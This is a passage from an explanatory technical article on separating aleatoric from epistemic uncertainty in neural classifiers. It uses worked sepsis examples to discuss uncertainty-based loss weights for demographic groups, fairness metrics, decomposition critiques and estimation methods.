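# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in neural classifiers, and aleatoric loss weights for demographic groups

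## Two kinds of uncertainty, and what unequal error rates mean

A classifier assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. It might predict, for example, whether a patient has sepsis or whether an applicant will repay a loan. Most neural classifiers give their answer as a probability. When that probability is near one half, the data may be ambiguous, so that nobody could do better with the same information. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. The network may also have learned too little about cases of that type, which is called epistemic uncertainty.

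Classifiers often make more mistakes on one demographic group than on another. A small body of recent work tries to even out these mistakes by using estimates of aleatoric uncertainty to change how much each group, or each case, counts during training.

### From features to a loss

A neural classifier takes in a list of numbers that describe a case, called features, such as age, temperature, or the brightness of each pixel in a scan. It passes them through layers of arithmetic and produces one raw score per class. Training adjusts the constants in this arithmetic, which are called parameters. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. Scores of 2 for "sepsis" and 0 for "no sepsis" become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. With two classes, the usual rule is to flag the patient if the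 probability of sepsis is above 0.5.

Classifiers are nearly always trained with cross-entropy loss, which measures how bad a prediction was by taking minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. If the patient above has sepsis, the loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. If not, it is −ln 0.12, or about 2.12. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss. Cross-entropy suits this purpose because it is a "proper scoring rule", as Valdenegro-Toro (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. This means that a prediction gets the best score on average only by matching the true probabilities. Accuracy lacks this property, since a patient with sepsis counts as one correct answer whether the network gave sepsis a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

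A loss weight is a number that multiplies a case's loss before the losses are added. In the notation of Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(θ),

where fᵢ is the loss on case *i* and wᵢ its weight. A weight of 2 does to the sum what a second copy of the case would do, and a weight of 0 deletes the case.

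Take ten patients with identical features, three of whom have sepsis. The prediction with the lowest total loss is 0.3. Double the weight of the three ill patients and the best prediction rises to 6/13, or 0.46. Double the weight of all ten and it stays at 0.3. (So a weight on a whole group does nothing by itself. It matters only when the group competes with other cases for the same parameters.)

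### Ambiguous data and scarce data

Two patients arrive at an emergency department with the same age, temperature, heart rate and white cell count. One has sepsis and the other does not. A program that receives only those four numbers has to give both patients the same probability of sepsis. If half of all such patients have sepsis, the correct output is 0.5, and training on more patients like these would not improve a network that already outputs it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the label that would remain even if one knew the true label probabilities for the given features.

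Now suppose the hospital's records cover 20,000 adults, of whom six have sickle-cell disease. Sepsis might be quite easy to recognise in these patients, but six records are too few for the network to learn how. Retraining it on another 20,000 adults could change its predictions for these patients considerably. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model of the data is right. More records of patients with sickle-cell disease would reduce it.

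*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares someone about to flip a coin, who is unsure whether it will land heads or tails, with someone who speaks no Swahili and is asked whether "kichwa" means head or tail. The second person may be exactly as unsure as the first, but could find the answer in a dictionary, while no book can tell the first how the coin will land. The paper also borrows the example of a weather forecaster, who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or very unsure of an estimate of 20% for lack of data. The probability alone does not show which situation the forecaster is in.

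By definition, aleatoric uncertainty depends on the given features. A further blood test might completely separate the two emergency patients and remove the ambiguity. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, make the same point with a die. All the uncertainty is aleatoric if nobody measures anything about the throw, but none of it would be if every relevant physical quantity were measured. Noise therefore depends on what is recorded about a patient as well as on the patient. If a clinic's standard measurements are less informative for women than for men, the women's data are noisier, even though their illness is no more random.

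For a number, Gruber and colleagues take the variance of the outcome given the features, or for classes the entropy, and count all other uncertainty as epistemic. (Not everyone draws the line there.) The entropy of a set of class probabilities p₁, p₂, … is

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have an entropy of 0.69, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have 0.33, and a certain outcome has 0. If half of the patients with some set of features have sepsis, the best possible network has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.69 on them, however much data it trains on. But a network can also output 0.5 because it hasn't learned the true probabilities, so the entropy of its prediction can differ from theirs. Researchers who want the aleatoric part therefore have to split the prediction's entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts, usually by comparing several models.

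Noise can also be the same everywhere or vary from case to case. The usual example is predicting a quantity such as blood pressure, where the measured value is a true function of the features plus a random error with variance σ². The noise is homoscedastic if σ² is constant and heteroscedastic if it depends on the input. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, give the example of judging distance from a photograph. A picture with rich texture and strong perspective lines should allow a confident estimate, while a picture of a blank wall should not. They also note that any classification task technically has input-dependent uncertainty. With two classes, for example, a label that is positive with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for the ambiguous emergency patients and 0.09 for patients with *p* = 0.9.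 A single noise figure for "women" or "men" is thus an average over clear and unclear cases, and two groups with very different mixtures of cases can have the same average.

### What counts as unequal

Suppose the sepsis classifier classifies 100 patients from group A, 40 of whom are ill, and 100 from group B, 20 of whom are ill.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference (B − A) | Ratio (B ÷ A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
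| Share of all patients flagged | 44/100 = 0.44 | 20/100 = 0.20 | −0.24 | 0.45 |
| Share of ill patients flagged (true positive rate) | 32/40 = 0.80 | 12/20 = 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.75 |
| Share of healthy patients flagged (false positive rate) | 12/60 = 0.20 | 8/80 = 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| Share of correct answers (accuracy) | 80/100 = 0.80 | 84/100 = 0.84 | +0.04 | 1.05 |

Demographic parity requires the first row to be equal. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, and equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed these last two criteria in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Equal accuracy concerns the bottom row. By that measure the classifier looks fine, although it misses 40% of the ill patients in group B and only 20% in group A. Its accuracy is even slightly higher for group B, because that group has more healthy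 people and the classifier is mostly right about them.

Demographic parity has a known defect when groups differ in how often they are actually ill. A perfect classifier would flag 40 patients in group A and 20 in group B, so it would fail demographic parity but pass the other three tests. Hardt and colleagues add that a decision-maker can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. But their own criteria assume that the labels are correct. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in group B, some "healthy" patients in the table are ill, and equal error rates against those labels would not mean that both groups receive equally good care.

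The choice between differences and ratios can change whether a gap looks large. False positive rates of 0.02 and 0.01 differ by only 0.01, which looks negligible, but the second is half the first, which looks alarming. Ratios also depend on whether one counts hits or misses. In the table, the true positive rates have a ratio of 0.75, whereas the miss rates, 0.40 and 0.20, have a ratio of 2. The difference is 0.20 in both cases, with opposite signs.

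The two proposals that matter most for aleatoric weighting compare groups' rates differently. *U-Fair* (Cheong, Bangar and colleagues, 2025), a method for detecting depression, divides women's rates by men's and accepts ratios from 0.80 to 1.20. The result can depend on which group's rate is the divisor, since a ratio of 0.82 passes but its inverse, 1.22, fails. *Fairness through Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Tahir, Cheng and Liu, 2023), which introduces the GAIA method, uses differences instead. For equalised odds, it averages the gaps in true and false positive rates, which gives 0.15 for the classifier in the table. The Fairlearn software library reports the larger of the two gaps, 0.20. Its documentation page, *Common fairness metrics*, also warns against treating a ratio above 0.8 as proof of fairness, because that "four-fifths rule" comes from US employment law and does not apply outside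 it.

These figures don't show how the groups became more equal. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) studies an older weighting scheme that doesn't use uncertainty. The scheme lowers the weight of any combination of group and label that is more common than it would be if the two were unrelated. For the patients in the table, it would give ill people in group A a weight of 0.75 and ill people in group B a weight of 1.5. In 3,000 simulated datasets, the scheme brought the groups' miss rates closer together. But where the group with more illness was also a minority, its miss rate rose by 6 percentage points, roughly 82 extra missed cases per 10,000 members, and that rise accounted for about three-quarters of the narrowing of the gap. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The simulated labels were correct by construction, so the weights were not correcting biased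 records. A reader who saw only the gap between groups, or the gap and overall accuracy, would have judged the scheme a success.

### The proposal, and the problem of direction

Aleatoric weighting estimates how noisy each group's data are and sets the loss weights based on those estimates. The difficulty is deciding whether a noisy group should get less weight or more, since either could be sensible.

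Suppose that, among patients with a certain set of features, half of those in group A and nine-tenths of those in group B have sepsis. The network does not receive the group as a feature, so it must predict one probability for all of these patients. With equal numbers and equal weights, the best prediction is 0.70. Group A is noisier (entropy 0.69 against 0.33). Halving its weight raises the shared prediction to 0.77, which is closer to group B's true rate and further from group A's. Doubling its weight instead lowers the prediction to 0.63.

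The argument for less weight is that noisy labels carry little information and shift the shared parameters at random, so everyone, including the noisy group, may gain if the network learns mainly from the clearer cases. The argument for more weight is that a group with many errors needs help, and reducing its losses makes training do less to correct those errors. Existing methods differ on which to do. Cheong and colleagues divide a group's loss by its estimated noise variance, so noise lowers the weight. In GAIA, the weight that Tahir and colleagues print in front of each case's cross-entropy rises with the case's estimated ambiguity. *FAST-CAD* (2025), a system for diagnosing stroke, keeps raising the relative weight of whichever demographic groups have the highest loss, regardless of the source of the errors.

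The same conflict appears in general work on weighting. Ren and colleagues described "two contradicting ideas" in methods that set weights from the training loss. Methods meant to handle wrong labels favour cases with a low loss, whose labels are more likely to be right, while methods meant to handle a rare class favour cases with a high loss, which are more likely to belong to that class. Neither rule works on a dataset with both problems. Ren and colleagues instead chose weights that lower the loss on a small, clean and balanced set of extra cases, and they argued that the problem is not well defined without some such reference.

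Demographic groups often have both problems at once. A minority group may be noisy because the features are less informative about it, and poorly learned because there are few records of it. If the noise estimate partly reflects the shortage of data, a rule that lowers the loss weight of noisy groups will also lower the weight of a group whose errors more training could have fixed. The case for aleatoric weights therefore depends heavily on how well aleatoric uncertainty can be estimated separately from epistemic uncertainty.

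The weights may also have no lasting effect in a large network. When a model is too simple to fit all the data, the weights affect which cases it gets wrong. A deep network can often fit every training case, leaving no training errors for the weights to shift. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class by as much as 256 to 1. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of test images that the networks labelled "dog". A penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. A later replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025),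 reached the same conclusion. Both studies weighted classes rather than demographic groups, but the same reasoning applies to groups, so the effect of a group weight may depend as much on when training stops as on the weight itself.

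## Splitting a prediction's uncertainty into two parts

Researchers usually split a prediction's uncertainty by comparing several models that all fit the training data, such as networks trained from different random starting points. If all the models give a patient a 0.5 probability of sepsis, the ambiguity probably lies in the data. If half give 0.99 and half give 0.01, some of them must be wrong, and the training data are not enough to tell which. Researchers call such a spread of predictions a second-order distribution, because it is a probability distribution over class probabilities.

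### The entropy decomposition

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set out the split that most later work uses. They developed it for networks that predict quantities, but it applies equally to classes. For a case with features *x*, an unknown label *y* and uncertain model parameters *W*, the formula is

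H(y | x) = E[H(y | W, x)] + I(y; W).

The left side is the total uncertainty, which is the entropy of the models' average prediction. The first term on the right is the average of the entropies of the models' individual predictions. If one of the models is right, its entropy is the uncertainty that would remain after finding out which one, so this average serves as the aleatoric part. The remainder is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, which serves as the epistemic part. It measures how much learning the right model would, on average, reduce the uncertainty about the label. It is zero when all the models agree, and it cannot be negative, because the entropy of an average prediction is never below the average of the entropies.

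Suppose there are only two models, and they are equally plausible. The table gives the split for four pairs of predictions, in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

| Probability of sepsis from each model | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.562 | 0.443 | 0.119 |

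The averaged prediction is 0.5 in the first two rows, so both have a total uncertainty of 0.693. In the first row, each model's entropy is 0.693, so the epistemic part is zero. In the second row, each model is nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.056, and the remaining 0.637 comes from disagreement between the models.

Mutual information is symmetric, so the epistemic term also measures how much we would learn about the parameters from seeing the label. This makes it well suited to active learning, the procedure of choosing which cases to label next. Depeweg and colleagues tried this on a curve whose noise varied along its length, with 750 training points, most in three clusters. The epistemic term was high in the gaps between the clusters, while total entropy did not distinguish them. After 150 rounds of collecting new points, the model whose new points were chosen by the epistemic term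 predicted test data better than the one whose points were chosen by total entropy (a log-likelihood of −1.79 against −1.92, where higher is better). The gain was larger on a simulated control problem and negligible on a third task, where the two scores behaved alike.

In the control problem, the epistemic term was highest where the system was hardest to learn, even though the data were scarcest elsewhere, so the term reflects more than a lack of data. However, these were toy problems with small networks, and the split depended on how the network was fitted. One setting gave results close to those of a slow reference method, but others did not.

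### What the two terms leave out

If a learner has seen no data and treats every probability of sepsis between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, the decomposition gives 0.5 nats of aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.193 nats of epistemic uncertainty. This is surprising, because one would expect nearly all of the learner's uncertainty to be epistemic. The aleatoric part is large because it is the average entropy of those probabilities, and most of them have fairly high entropy.

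This example is central to the criticism in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022). The aleatoric term averages over the learner's current beliefs, which may be wrong. In the example, the true noise could be anything from 0 to 0.693, so 0.5 is neither an upper nor a lower bound on it. An ignorant learner would get the same figure as one that knew all the probabilities were equally common.

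Wimmer and colleagues also checked how the terms behave in practice, using image classifiers and ten predictions per image. As they increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the available images, the aleatoric estimate should have settled towards the true noise from below. In three of four cases it started high and fell. It also fell considerably when they gave each network in an ensemble more capacity, although the images were no less ambiguous than before. Both results are awkward for anyone who wants to read the aleatoric term as a property of the data. (Benchmarks of how closely the two estimates move together point the same way.)

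Wimmer and colleagues object that mutual information measures conflict between models, whereas epistemic uncertainty is supposed to mean ignorance. For example, a learner may have ruled out every possibility except that patients like this one always have sepsis or that they never do. Its mutual information is then 0.693, the highest possible value and more than three times the value for a learner that has seen nothing. Wimmer and colleagues consider this backwards, since the first learner clearly knows more.

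That verdict is open to dispute. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in the ICLR Blogposts essay *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, use the same case to show that researchers define epistemic uncertainty in incompatible ways. If it means disagreement about the outcome, the learner with two possible models left has the maximum amount, but if it means the number of models still possible, the learner has almost none. Other researchers measure it by how far a case lies from the training data, and the example does not give enough information to do that. The first definition seems reasonable for someone who has to treat the patient, because the two remaining models call for opposite treatments, and the second seems reasonable for someone asking how much the training data have taught the learner.

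In each of the last two rows of the table, the models' probabilities are 0.4 apart, but the epistemic term is 0.082 in one row and 0.119 in the other because entropy changes faster near 0 and 1. Two demographic groups on which the models disagree equally could therefore get different epistemic scores just because the illness is more common in one of them. The third row also has a low score for two models that disagree about which outcome is more likely. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes an alternative that compares the models' predictions pair by pair. It is more sensitive to such disagreements, but it has no upper limit and can become very large when one model gives a class a probability close to zero.

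Adding the parts together also causes a problem. At the start of learning, ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two share a scale and the parts must sum to the total, aleatoric uncertainty has to be zero at that point, even for a coin toss. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty gives, at best, a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

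### Measuring one label at a time

Some of the same researchers later proposed a fix in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024). They turn a problem with many classes into yes-or-no questions, one per class, then measure the uncertainty about each answer and add up the results.

The two parts can be defined through losses. Total uncertainty is the lowest average loss that a forecaster could achieve knowing only how plausible each model is. Aleatoric uncertainty is the lowest average loss for a forecaster who knows the true probability. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between them, which is the extra loss from not knowing the true probability. This gives adding the two parts a clear meaning, but both losses are averaged over the learner's own beliefs, so a learner with wrong beliefs will still misjudge the aleatoric uncertainty.

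With cross-entropy as the loss, each yes-or-no question has the same entropy split as before. With squared error, the parts become variances. If Θ is the uncertain probability of a label, then

total variance = E[Θ(1 − Θ)] + Var(Θ),

where the first term is aleatoric and the second epistemic. For models that give 0.99 and 0.01, the total of 0.25 splits into about 0.01 and 0.24. The last two rows of the table now both have an epistemic part of 0.04, so equal disagreement gets an equal score wherever it occurs. But variance does not settle the argument about ignorance. It gives 0.25 to the learner that has narrowed the probability to 0 or 1 and only 0.083 to the learner that has seen nothing.

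Measuring uncertainty separately for each label is useful when there are several classes. Sale and colleagues trained an ensemble on medical scans of patients with melanoma, lung cancer, lymphoma or no malignant tumour. For one image, both kinds of uncertainty were low for melanoma and high for lung cancer and lymphoma, so it may help to have experts annotate more images of those two diseases. A single score for the whole image would not have shown which diseases were uncertain. On general tasks, such as recognising unfamiliar kinds of images, the old and new scores performed almost equally well.

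The label-wise approach makes less difference for a classifier with only two classes, such as depressed and not depressed. Answering one of the two questions also answers the other, so the label-wise entropy is twice the ordinary entropy. The choice between entropy and variance still matters.

### Irreducible with which features?

Whether someone can reduce an uncertainty depends on what they are allowed to change. Textbooks often describe aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible and epistemic uncertainty as reducible, but adding a feature can move uncertainty from one category to the other.

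Gruber and colleagues derive how much moves. Let *Z* be something that nobody recorded. The variance of the outcome given the recorded features *x* is then

Var(Y | x) = E[Var(Y | x, Z)] + E[(E[Y | x, Z] − E[Y | x])²].

The first term is the average noise that would remain if *Z* were known. The second is the average squared error from leaving *Z* out. Both terms are aleatoric to a researcher who has only *x*, but the second is epistemic to one who knows that *Z* exists and could be measured.

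In the earlier example, *Z* is the group, and half the patients in group A and nine-tenths in group B have sepsis, although all have identical features. The best shared prediction was 0.7, which has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance within the groups averages only 0.17, so the other 0.04 comes from predicting without knowing the group.

| | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
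| Variance when the group is known | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Variance when the group is unknown | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

For group A, the noise estimate made without the group is too low. Gruber and colleagues prove that omitting a feature raises the noise on average but can lower it for some cases. A network that cannot tell the groups apart assigns these patients the same noise, even though group A's data are noisier. Many developers omit the group in the hope of being fair, but this changes the noise estimate that aleatoric loss weights rely on.

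The choice of model causes a similar problem. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, more data will not remove the error, so it looks irreducible, but a more flexible model would remove it. As Kirchhof and colleagues point out, some definitions therefore count the error as aleatoric and others as epistemic. Comparing several models does not help if all of them are straight lines, since they will make similar wrong predictions and the decomposition will count the error as aleatoric. *Position* (2025), by Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, criticises second-order methods for missing this component of epistemic uncertainty. A very flexible network solves the problem only if the necessary features are available and accurate, and Gruber and colleagues say they often are not.

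In an earlier debate among engineers, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, proposed that an uncertainty is epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if they do not. Kirchhof and colleagues adapt the argument to a chatbot that can ask follow-up questions. Its uncertainty about the right answer is reducible while it can still ask a question and irreducible when it has to answer with the information it has. The uncertainty becomes reducible again if there is another question the chatbot can ask.

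In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) define reducible uncertainty as the current uncertainty minus the uncertainty expected after unlimited further data. Calculating it requires specifying the loss, the method that turns data into predictions, and the policy for collecting new data. Changing any of these can change the result. Under this definition, the average entropy in the standard decomposition only estimates the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data. They show that this estimate can be poor when data are limited, even for very simple models that are guaranteed to converge to the truth eventually.

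These estimates can be useful in active learning despite being poor. Bickford Smith and colleagues examined experiments in which total entropy was the better estimate of how much uncertainty would eventually disappear, yet choosing cases by mutual information led to better predictions. They attribute this to mutual information better tracking what the model will learn from the next few labels, which is all active learning needs. But aleatoric weighting depends on the estimate's actual value, because a rule that divides a group's loss by its estimated noise carries any error in the estimate directly into the weight.

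### When more of the same data cannot help

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, June 2026) proves that the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty contradicts Kendall and Gal's definition of it as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data".

The proof uses a small example. Each case has one feature, *X*, which is 0 or 1. A single hidden toss of a fair coin sets a number *J* to 0 or 1 for all cases. When *X* = 0, each label is a fresh coin toss, independent of *J*. When *X* = 1, the label always equals *J*. Every training case has *X* = 0, and the task is to predict the label of a case with *X* = 1.

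The best available prediction is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is log 2, or 0.693. Anyone who knew *J* would know the label for certain, so the aleatoric part is zero and the whole 0.693 is epistemic. A million more training cases would leave the epistemic term at 0.693, because all of them would have *X* = 0 and give no information about *J*. A single case with *X* = 1 would then reduce the term to zero, because its label reveals *J*.

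All of the uncertainty is epistemic by the standard measure, but none of it is by the "enough data" definition, because no amount of the training data reduces it. It cannot be called aleatoric either, since one observation removes it completely. Young concludes that there are three categories. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when *J* is known. Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data from the same source, while mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty shrinks only with data from a different source.

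This could matter for fairness if *X* = 1 stands for membership of a group that is missing from the data. Suppose a blood marker either always or never indicates sepsis in group B, and a hospital has records only from group A, in whom the marker is uninformative. More records from group A would not show which is true of group B, but one patient from group B would. No loss weight would help, because there are no losses from group B to multiply. This is only an illustration, as Young's example is abstract and does not concern demographic groups. Real groups also share most of their biology, so records from one usually help at least a little with another.

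The result does not require perfectly clean labels or a complete absence of data at *X* = 1. If the labels at *X* = 1 differ from *J* one time in ten, the uncertainty splits into 0.325 aleatoric and 0.368 epistemic, and data at *X* = 0 still do not change the epistemic part. Ten observations at *X* = 1 reduce it to below 0.01. If a small share of the training data comes from *X* = 1, the epistemic part eventually vanishes as the dataset grows, so the contradiction with the textbook definition strictly disappears. But this can take a lot of data. With one such case in 10,000 and a dataset of 5,000, Young's bound guarantees that at least 0.092 remains on average. For a hospital with a fixed number of records, a very rare group therefore presents much the same problem as an absent one.

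Extra data can increase the epistemic term. Suppose *J* and the label are two independent coin tosses, and a sensor then reports whether they match. Before the report, knowing *J* would not help predict the label, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. After the report, knowing *J* would reveal the label, so all the uncertainty is epistemic. The total stays at 0.693. Young shows a milder version of this effect in a standard statistical model, where the epistemic term rose from 0.0115 with two observations to 0.0145 with 32.

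### Agreement between networks as false reassurance

Young's other main result concerns ensembles, which estimate epistemic uncertainty from disagreement between separately trained networks. In the example with noisy labels, half the members of a correct ensemble would predict 0.9 and half 0.1, and their disagreement would equal the true epistemic uncertainty of 0.368. But minimising cross-entropy does not make a network settle on one value of *J*. If training covers many simulated problems, each with its own hidden *J*, the prediction with the lowest average loss is 0.5, and every network converges on it.

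Young trained ensembles of eight small networks in this way. Their measured disagreement fell from 0.231 after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. Since the total stays near 0.693, the decomposition would label almost all of it aleatoric, giving an estimate about twice the true aleatoric uncertainty of 0.325. The networks' probabilities would also pass a calibration check, because about half of the labels at *X* = 1 are positive across the simulated problems.

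Most ensembles are trained on a single dataset, which is closer to another case Young analyses. When a model has more parameters than there are records, many parameter settings fit the data perfectly, and training stops at one near its random starting point. For linear models, Young derives a formula in which the ensemble members' disagreement depends on how widely their starting points are scattered, which the programmer chooses. Simulations with 60 parameters and 20 records matched the formula closely. The disagreement equalled the true epistemic uncertainty only when the scatter happened to be the right size.

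Real ensembles fall somewhere between these two cases, so the results don't show how wrong a given estimate will be, only that the error can go in either direction. Too little disagreement between ensemble members is more worrying for aleatoric weighting, because a group that the data barely cover would then look noisy and could lose weight as a result.

If the training data contain no information about *J*, the epistemic term never falls as more data accumulate, so a clear fall shows that the data contain some. Young turned this into a statistical test for the problem, which gave the right answer in all 20 simulated trials. However, the test requires a known list of candidate models from which to calculate the epistemic term exactly. A hospital with an ordinary classifier has no such list, and it cannot use ensemble disagreement instead, because that is the quantity in doubt.

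### Why researchers still use the split

Most researchers would reply to Young that they don't mean "reducible" so literally, only that some data or other could in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young accepts that this avoids the contradiction, but notes that one then has to say which data, which is the purpose of the three-way division. Young also argues that the literal meaning is still used in practice. Some active-learning systems collect more of the same data when epistemic uncertainty is high, and some researchers test an estimate by checking that it shrinks as the dataset grows.

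The reply does preserve the basic distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If epistemic uncertainty means not knowing which model of the data is right, Young's example is plainly epistemic, and that definition doesn't imply that more records will help. But "epistemic" can then no longer be treated as another word for "fixable with more data".

Most critics draw a similarly modest conclusion. Gillis and Trappenberg call the decomposition "a modeling convention" that depends on the chosen models and features. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen considered the categories useful in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the two words as a rough guide, provided authors also state exactly what they mean and what they want the estimate to do. Bickford Smith and colleagues go further and would replace the distinction with their own framework, which also starts from a stated decision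 and method of collecting data.

The convention is useful in practice once someone has fixed those choices. Gruber and colleagues cite experiments in which labelling cases with high epistemic uncertainty improved a model more than labelling random cases or those with the highest entropy. A hospital could similarly use the split to decide how to reduce its errors for group B. If the errors come from noise that can't be reduced with its current measurements, it needs a better measurement. If they come from too few records, it should keep collecting them, and if its clinics rarely see group B, it has to recruit patients elsewhere.

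Researchers who use an aleatoric loss weight should at least state which features the network receives, whether those features include demographic group, and which population the records represent. Two teams that make different choices can get different noise figures for the same patients, and both can be correct.

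## How neural classifiers estimate aleatoric uncertainty

Even with a fixed set of features and a fixed population, a hospital cannot measure the noise directly from its records. Few patients share exactly the same features, so the hospital can rarely count sepsis cases among identical patients. A network has to estimate the probability of sepsis from similar patients instead, and errors in that probability carry over to its noise estimate.

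### The entropy of a single prediction

The simplest estimate is the entropy of an ordinary classifier's output, which requires only one network, one pass per patient and the usual labels. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) gives the standard justification. The output estimates the label's true probability and does not account for the uncertainty that comes from training on few records, so it can express only aleatoric uncertainty. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which Valdenegro-Toro describes, for example, uses softmax entropy to estimate aleatoric uncertainty and measures epistemic uncertainty separately, by how densely the training cases surround the new case in the network's internal features.

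The argument works only if the output is close to the true probability. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, warn that networks often stay confident on inputs far from any training case, where low entropy is uninformative. Gillis and Trappenberg are more optimistic about familiar inputs, citing evidence that recent architectures are often better calibrated than older ones. In a well-calibrated network, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.

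A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant *T* chosen on held-out data. Scores of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, with an entropy of 0.37. With *T* = 2, the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27, and the entropy rises to 0.58. Scaling takes very little computation and doesn't change the predicted class. But with two classes, it can't change how patients rank by uncertainty. It also applies the same *T* to every patient, so if the network is overconfident about group A and underconfident about group B, the best *T* may be close to 1 and leave both groups' entropies wrong.

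### Several predictions for one patient

The entropy decomposition estimates aleatoric uncertainty as the average entropy of several predictions for the same patient. Monte Carlo dropout, Bayes by Backprop and deep ensembles can all produce these predictions, but they require very different amounts of computation.

Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on after training, typically with 10% to 50% of a layer's units switched off at random, so every pass gives a slightly different prediction. Any network that already uses dropout can do this without retraining, but the repeated passes slow prediction. Kendall and Gal used 50 per image and report that this often made prediction 50 times slower. The dropout rate also controls both how strongly training restrains the network and how much the predictions vary, and a rate that suits one purpose may not suit the other.

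Bayes by Backprop replaces every parameter with a normal distribution, which has a mean and a variance, so the network has twice as many numbers to learn. Each prediction draws a fresh set of parameters from these distributions. Training minimises

KL(q ‖ prior) − E[log P(data | W)],

where *q* is the learned distribution over the parameters *W* and KL measures how far it lies from a distribution chosen in advance. The second term is the usual cross-entropy, averaged over draws. The random draws make training unstable. Valdenegro-Toro writes that the method fails on large models because the loss explodes, and that a refinement called Flipout, which gives each case in a batch its own random change to the parameters, helps but does not remove the problem.

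A deep ensemble usually has five separately trained networks, so it takes five times as much computation to train and run as one network, and five times the storage. Gillis and Trappenberg call it the de facto gold standard. They attribute its advantage to separately trained networks reaching different solutions that fit the data about equally well, whereas dropout and Bayes by Backprop explore variations on one solution. The advantage narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated. Ensembles whose members share most of their parameters need less computation and storage, but can lose the advantage entirely. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 finding that the members of one such ensemble, BatchEnsemble, are nearly identical.

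As in Young's simulations, a method that produces too little disagreement between networks makes the data look too noisy. Heiss and colleagues point out that developers normally choose the batch size, learning rate and dropout rate without considering how much the networks will disagree. Researchers also differ on how to use the training data. Some give each network its own random sample of the records, which increases disagreement, while the original method for deep ensembles trains every network on the full set. Two hospitals could therefore both follow reputable advice and get different noise estimates from the same patients.

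### Predicting noise on the scores

Kendall and Gal gave the network a separate output for noise. Their idea is easiest to follow for a network that predicts a quantity *y*, such as blood pressure. It outputs a prediction *f* and a variance σ², and training minimises

(y − f)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ².

Suppose the prediction misses by 3. The loss is 4.5 if the network gives a variance of 1, 1.6 if it gives 9, and 2.3 if it gives 100. A large variance shrinks the error term, but the logarithm charges for it, and the lowest loss is at 9, the squared error. Nobody has to supply noise labels. Over many similar inputs, the best variance is their average squared error. (With one variance per task instead of one per case, the formula becomes a way to weight whole tasks.)

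The method can overestimate noise because the squared error includes mistakes that better training would have fixed, and σ² includes these along with real noise. It can also underestimate noise when a large network memorises its training labels, because the network then makes no training errors and the loss no longer favours predicting any noise. This may partly explain why Valdenegro-Toro finds that underestimated noise is a common problem.

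A classifier's loss has no squared error term, so Kendall and Gal add the noise to the logits, the classifier's raw scores.

1. Pass the case through the network to get a score *f* and a noise size σ for each class.
2. Draw *T* sets of standard normal random numbers ε, and compute softmax(f + σε) for each set.
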